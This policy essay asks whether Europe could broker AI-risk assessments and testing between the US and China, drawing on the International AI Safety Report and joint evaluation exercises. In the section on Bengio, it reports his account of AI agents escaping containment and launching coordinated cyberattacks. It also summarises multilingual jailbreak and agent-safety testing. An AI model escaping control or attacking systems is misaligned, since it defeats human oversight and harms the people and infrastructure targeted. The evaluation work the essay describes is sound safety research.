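Europe might also earn standing by summarising what scientists know about AI risks, which requires no access to anyone's model. A scientific assessment report reviews the research on a question and sets out what experts know, how far they agree and how sure they are. The best-known example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which produced six such assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so a minister can tell a firm finding from a guess.

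A report like this could have helped in the bioweapon dispute, where country B cited a computer-based study and country A cited a laboratory trial. If scientists from both countries had agreed in the report a year earlier that computer tests alone cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, B would have found it awkward to rely on such a test. The report would have settled part of the argument about method before either side knew which answer it wanted, though it would not have covered A's new model.

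### Why governments listen to experts

The standard explanation of how experts influence international policy comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In his introduction to a special journal issue, Haas (1992) argued that governments facing a complex technical problem may not know where their own interests lie, so they turn to specialists. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical goal. If several governments consult members of the same community, their policies may converge. On nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer, experts framed the problem first and so influenced the negotiations that followed.

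AI researchers fit this description only partly. In the bioweapon dispute, each side could find competent scientists to support its view of which kind of test counts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, the risks a mediator would most likely have to deal with.

Haas himself thought that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what experts can achieve. One study in the same issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Frontier AI is hardly such an area. The evidence for the theory is also thinner than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research focused narrowly on single cases and groups of scientists. Single cases can't show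 how often governments ignore their experts.

David Cash and colleagues offered a more practical test in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies their ideas to warnings of eruptions. Scientific advice has to meet three conditions at once, which *From regional climate models to usable information* defines roughly as follows:

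- **Credibility:** the work meets accepted scientific standards.
- **Relevance:** it helps with a decision that someone actually faces.
- **Legitimacy:** its authors worked fairly and took account of the interests of the people affected.

Cash, Clark and Alcock examine trade-offs between salience, credibility and legitimacy. The IPCC has accepted a large trade-off. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for any of them to disown the findings. But a full report takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). An AI report on that schedule would describe models that were no longer in use.

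### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the closest thing to an IPCC report on frontier AI, began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU supported a British plan for a shared account of the science. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out between the full editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The February 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks.

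The report summarises other people's research. Its authors do not test models for it, and they make no policy recommendations.

Britain pays for most of the report's production. A procurement notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), describes a £720,000 contract with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, to hire the writers, designers and proofreaders for the 2026 edition. A British minister appointed Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, to chair the report. He sets its final scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and manages the drafting. AISI hosts the secretariat. The contract is about 1% of AISI's annual budget, so Europe could easily afford something similar, although the figure excludes AISI staff time.

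Continental Europeans do much of the work on these reports. The table uses the contributor list in the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. The table's third row counts advisory panel nominees by who nominated them.

| Role | Total | EU and Switzerland | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, lead writers and chapter leads | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All writers, without the chair | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Advisory panel | 32 | 8 | 25% |
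| Secretariat | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The eight panel nominees come from the EU itself, six of its member states and Switzerland, but the panel gives only technical feedback. The whole secretariat works for AISI or Mila. Continental Europe therefore has almost no part in managing the report, despite its large part in writing it.

### Whose standing does it raise?

Bengio has probably gained the most. He now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, long before the report, so it is hard to know how much the report added to his standing.

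Britain gets much of the institutional credit. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* calls the first edition a "U.K. government report", and the British Crown owns the copyright of the second. Bengio and two ministers, one British and one Indian, wrote the second edition's forewords.

*Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article about the report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, mentions Bengio, Mila, the summit in Britain and China's place among the countries that nominated or supported experts. It does not mention the EU or any continental institution, although half the report's leaders work in continental Europe. One newspaper article is only slight evidence of how Beijing sees the report.

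Governments tend to present the report as partly their own. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the findings and names Australia's member of the advisory panel, Liming Zhu. China also has a nominee on the panel. The United States supported the 2025 edition but, after giving feedback on earlier drafts, declined to back the 2026 edition without explaining why. It was leaving several other international arrangements at about the same time.

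American scientists took part anyway. Eleven of the 33 writers worked at American organisations, compared with one at a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI in Beijing. In Cash's terms, the American government's refusal hurt the report's legitimacy much more than its credibility. A European report could also lose American government support for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### What the EU's own advisers have published

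The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the European Commission, published a joint statement on AI on 16 November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. They would let low-risk uses of AI develop faster, but want stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

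DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists four recommendations: keep the rules strong, match the pace of development to the danger, build independent capacity to evaluate models, and create an ecosystem for safety and continuous learning. It says the Commission called a joint statement by the two groups an unusual step.

The statement is policy advice to the EU, not a scientific assessment, and its abstract presents no test results. It urges the EU to enforce the AI Act and stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures", which officials in Washington would easily recognise as a reference to them. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies and non-European actors that develop it. That is sensible advice, but a government deciding whether to trust a European finding could quote it as an admission that Europe still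 lacks this ability.

The statement was less than three weeks old in early December, so American or Chinese officials were unlikely to be citing it yet. They also have little reason to start, because it is addressed to Brussels and concerns what Brussels should do.

The EU has no regular report on systemic risk that is nearly as prominent as Bengio's. The AI Office and JRC article in *Science* was about how to choose tests, and the Expert Forum's findings of July 2026 were mainly about competitiveness. AISI's trends report, by contrast, contains results from two years of its own testing, so anyone who uses those figures has to cite AISI.

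### Could Europe lead a standing body?

The International AI Safety Report has no permanent host. The contract with Mila ran for ten and a half months, and the minister extended Bengio's appointment by one year. Pouget and colleagues recommended replacing this arrangement with two linked reports. The UN would produce a broad report with its member states closely involved, and independent scientists would lead a yearly report on advanced AI, published by another organisation.

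The UN has since set up its part, a scientific panel. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from security to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva that month, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A European body would therefore have to offer something narrower, faster or more technical.

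Other bodies are candidates for that job. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for the world's AI safety institutes to write joint reports once or twice a year. Another group of researchers wants NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to organise the consensus. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues scored three possible hosts, including the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, and the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

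| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Robustness here means that political and commercial disputes involving the host do not distort the work. The EU was not among the candidates, and it would probably score worst on this criterion. It has the money and enough researchers, but the Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, and readers everywhere would associate the report with the EU's trade disputes with Washington and Beijing.

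Supporters of a European report could point to the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change. The British government alone commissioned it, yet the UN drew on it because it was good and relevant, according to Pouget and colleagues. On this view, Europe only needs to write the best report to gain recognition.

The Stern Review could rely largely on published climate science, but the newest data on frontier models belong to the developers, and testing institutes see only some of them. The first International AI Safety Report used only published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified material. As a result, the second edition's account of biological risk relies on companies' voluntary disclosures for one of its main points. It reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that their models would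 help novices make weapons.

This objection seems decisive to me in a dispute over one new model. A synthesis would arrive months after the developer and AISI had finished their tests, and both governments would rather hear from whoever ran them. The objection is weaker for disputes about method. Nobody needs secret data to decide how many attempts a test requires or whether a refusal should count as a failure, and governments could agree on such matters years before they needed the answers.

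The EU also has an unusual source of data in the Model Reports that companies send the AI Office. These reports are confidential, and publishing only totals might not protect them. Suppose five companies report and the Office announces that three of their models have reached their developers' highest biological tier. If four of the companies have already published their results, anyone can work out the fifth company's. Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries to filter, combine and anonymise companies' data, but with so few frontier developers, even a careful intermediary would have to leave out many interesting numbers.

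### What a European report would need

New data would do the most to distinguish a European report from existing ones. Researchers could start by collecting it from open-weight models, but they would need agreements with developers or AISI to study closed ones. They could also follow the IPCC, which compares risk models built by separate teams. Testers in several countries could each estimate how much a given AI model helps a novice, and the report would include every estimate. If the estimates varied widely, governments would know not to rely on any single test.

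A yearly edition with updates every few months would probably be frequent enough. Publication dates should be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a report that appeared during a trade dispute or just before a Commission decision would look like part of that dispute or decision.

Recruiting American authors should be easy, since so many worked on the 2026 report without their government's support. Recruiting Chinese authors would take more effort. They should have senior roles and some control over which questions the report covers, because a single Chinese writer among 33 can correct mistakes but is unlikely to affect the scope. Governments could comment on drafts, as long as the authors published the comments and kept the final say. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the underlying problem of protecting an assessment body from commercial and geopolitical pressure without losing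 the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

The authors would also have to be independent of the AI Office, or developers would be as wary of them as of the regulator. For the same reason, the AI Act's Scientific Panel is the wrong body to write the report. A firm rule against giving the Office unpublished company data would help, but placing the project outside the EU institutions would be more convincing.

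The OECD and the International Science Council have their headquarters in Paris. The council's main weakness as a host is that much of its money is tied to individual projects, which Europe could fix with a grant paid in advance. Five editions at the price of the Mila contract would cost about €4 million, less than half the value of the AI Office's tender. A secretariat would cost extra. Paying in advance would also stop the EU from cutting funding over a finding it disliked. The council would get most of the credit, much as Britain does now, but a European mediator could cite the report in Washington and Beijing without defending it as Europe's own.

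## Have Washington and Beijing relied on European expertise so far?

Washington has used European technical work, though the clearest examples are Swiss and British. CAISI tested an American model with ETH Zurich's AgentDojo and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with Britain's AISI. No comparable public record exists for Beijing. Neither government is known to have asked an EU body to settle a question about a frontier model.

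### Technical work that included both sides

American and Chinese experts have done little technical work together on frontier AI risk. Three exchanges between 2023 and 2026 stand out, not counting summits.

| Exchange | Result | What continental Europeans contributed |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Joint statements by senior scientists | No convener of the first meeting |
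| International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026 | Survey of the evidence | Drafting, including half the leaders of the 2026 edition |
| Singapore Consensus, April 2025 | List of research priorities | Comments on a draft |

None of the three involved testing a model, so Europeans had no chance to supply a test that both sides then ran.

The Singapore Consensus is the most instructive of the three, because a small country with no frontier developer organised it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight wrote a draft. Three members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila in Montreal and one in Singapore. The committee sent the draft to more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who discussed it in April 2025. The committee revised it over several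 rounds.

The final text sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals gain by sharing what they know, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Examples include risk thresholds and some verification methods, which a mediator between Washington and Beijing would need.

Nobody on the planning committee worked at a European institution. The wider group included Simon Möller of the AI Office, Agnès Delaborde of INESIA, people from the Paris organisations SaferAI and PRISM Eval, and three from AISI. It also included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Europeans' comments may have improved the text, but others had decided what it would cover. All the contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, which probably made agreement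 easier and certainly made it less binding.

### A testing network without China

Government testers have an international network that does not include China. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to create it, according to UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation network. It began that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, so France has a seat separate from the EU's.

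CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that in December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and changed its mandate to concentrate on how to test models well. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. CAISI, which hosted the meeting in San Diego, said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts and that it would continue to advocate for American interests. By CAISI's account, Washington has contributed at least as much expertise to the network as it has gained from it.

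The members have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Singapore led the second, which tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts, on topics such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaks, into nine other languages. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and France's Mistral Large. Another model judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked its judgements. Safeguards in the other languages stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results and were weakest against jailbreaks. But most languages had only one test run and few human reviewers. Australians ran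 the independent check on Mandarin, one of the languages tested.

The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In the best combinations of model and risk, the agents behaved safely 60–70% of the time, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations, which used different models and tasks. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient. France wrote new tasks and tools, varied the test settings, and translated and annotated results.

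Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Testers from AISI, the AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two public sets of exercises, with ten attempts per task. Each institute then varied a different factor, such as the randomness of the model's output or the limit on how much text it could produce. Other members helped read the transcripts.

A mediator would find it especially useful to know that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults can make a model look less capable than it is, and a government that wanted it to look harmless would have no reason to mention them. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and runs into faults on 40% of the other 60, or 24. If it could have solved half of those on a working computer, its score should have been 52.

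The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) stresses that the Office was one of only three members to run the cyber evaluations. Few regulators have that experience. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish running a test from deciding what to test and how to score it. They reviewed every member's published role in all three exercises and use the AI Office as their example of an institute that runs tests others designed. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models.

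The exercises provide even less evidence of whether Washington trusts European results. The American institute helped to lead the first, but it is not among the participants named in the second or in the full report on the third, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The AI Office therefore did its best-documented testing without the Americans or the Chinese.

The network has since turned to guidance. Its first best-practice document, announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. It is meant to complement an American guide from NIST. INESIA wrote an accompanying paper on what to prioritise when money, access and experts are scarce. It advises testers to first identify the decision the test should inform, then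 start with something cheap. Singapore and South Korea have meanwhile kept testing agents together, without a European partner. Their *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether agents leak information during 12 routine office tasks.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

In September 2026, European leaders tried to create a body in which both powers might one day accept shared testing. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal at the United Nations. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

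- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

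The first request resembles the EU code's rule on external evaluators, but without the exceptions. The third goes well beyond anything in EU law. The text does not name any verifiers, so it leaves open whether European testers would be involved.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch. Besides Finland, seven EU members took part, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but the United States and China still had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

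Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported. That position rules out the proposed institution, whatever its technical merits.

China's position is less clear. It did not sign, but it is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Finnish–Norwegian text also works through UN members, so its wording may not be why Beijing stayed away. China has an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. A week before the call, China's foreign ministry had attacked "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).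 It was responding to Dario Amodei, who had called for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Beijing may well suspect that any Western safety proposal comes with the same limits on chip sales.

Neither government has cited a lack of European expertise in its public objections. That is weak evidence, since diplomats rarely tell a would-be host that it is incompetent, but it suggests that a better-staffed AI Office would not have changed the American answer.

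### An invitation to the frontier labs

Five days before the call, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also wanted closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, as Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported, but China is unlikely to see itself as one of them.

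By early December there was no public sign that the meeting had taken place. The Commission was now weighing formal investigations of the two best-known guests, OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and several of the biggest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. No public evidence connects the pledge with von der Leyen's invitation, but the pledge suggests that companies will discuss testing with European governments when the conversation is not with their regulator.

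### Singapore and Britain as brokers

Singapore has some technical expertise, so its success as a broker doesn't show that a broker needs none. Its institute led the second joint test and half of the third, and ran the models for all ten languages. Singapore lacks AISI's record of finding dangerous capabilities in unreleased frontier models. For the Consensus, it made up for this with outside scientists, who were seven of the eight planners.

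Moderate expertise was enough for Singapore to convene experts and help them draft the Consensus because nobody asked it for a verdict. This fits mediation theory. The Consensus covers which research is worth doing and leaves out policy. A dispute like the one over the bioweapon requires access to the models, which professors brought in from elsewhere could not have supplied. It is still unknown whether Singapore could check facts between the two powers.

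Britain, by contrast, has by far the best testing record in Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham, the prime minister, is offering Britain as an honest broker when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact under which people can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent bodies check safety, and safeguards prevent misuse. AISI is to draft standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) makes clear that other governments have not yet agreed to any of this.

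AISI's expertise has given Britain something to propose, but neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have asked it to mediate. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both countries on board. Burnham has made it harder to bring Beijing on board. In the UN speech in which he promoted global rules, he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Washington may be more receptive to terms proposed by an ally, but the partnership gives Beijing another reason to doubt British test results.

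### Too little knowledge or too little acceptance?

The EU may have played a limited part because it knows too little to be useful, or because Washington and Beijing would not accept it however much it knew. Separating these explanations is possible with other cases but not with the EU's own record, because the EU has been weak in both expertise and acceptability to the two powers.

Britain is the best evidence that acceptance matters. If knowledge were enough, AISI's record should have brought Britain some role between Washington and Beijing, but it has not. Singapore is further evidence, since it knows less about frontier models than Britain does and still got American and Chinese researchers to agree on a text.

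The joint tests show that knowledge matters too. The network's other members had already accepted the AI Office, but it still ran tests that others had designed. This evidence dates from July 2025, before the Office's contractors started work, so the gap in knowledge may have narrowed.

American testers adopted AgentDojo, a Swiss tool, apparently without worrying about Swiss politics, because they could read the code and run it themselves. A method that anyone can check is much easier to accept than a verdict that others have to take on trust. European researchers could probably get Washington and Beijing to use their methods long before either government would let a European institute judge its models.

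Both explanations also assume that the two powers want a third party. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed AI directly in New York, where Bessent proposed the incident notifications. No European took part, and a simple notification may not require one. The two powers would need outside help more if they disagreed about what caused an incident.

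AISI's standards for the G20 should provide better evidence than any of these cases. Detailed technical objections from Chinese officials would show that they at least take British expertise seriously enough to dispute it. If they refuse to discuss the text because an American ally wrote it, better tests would not have helped, and European officials would have to consider whether China would also reject an EU text without discussion.
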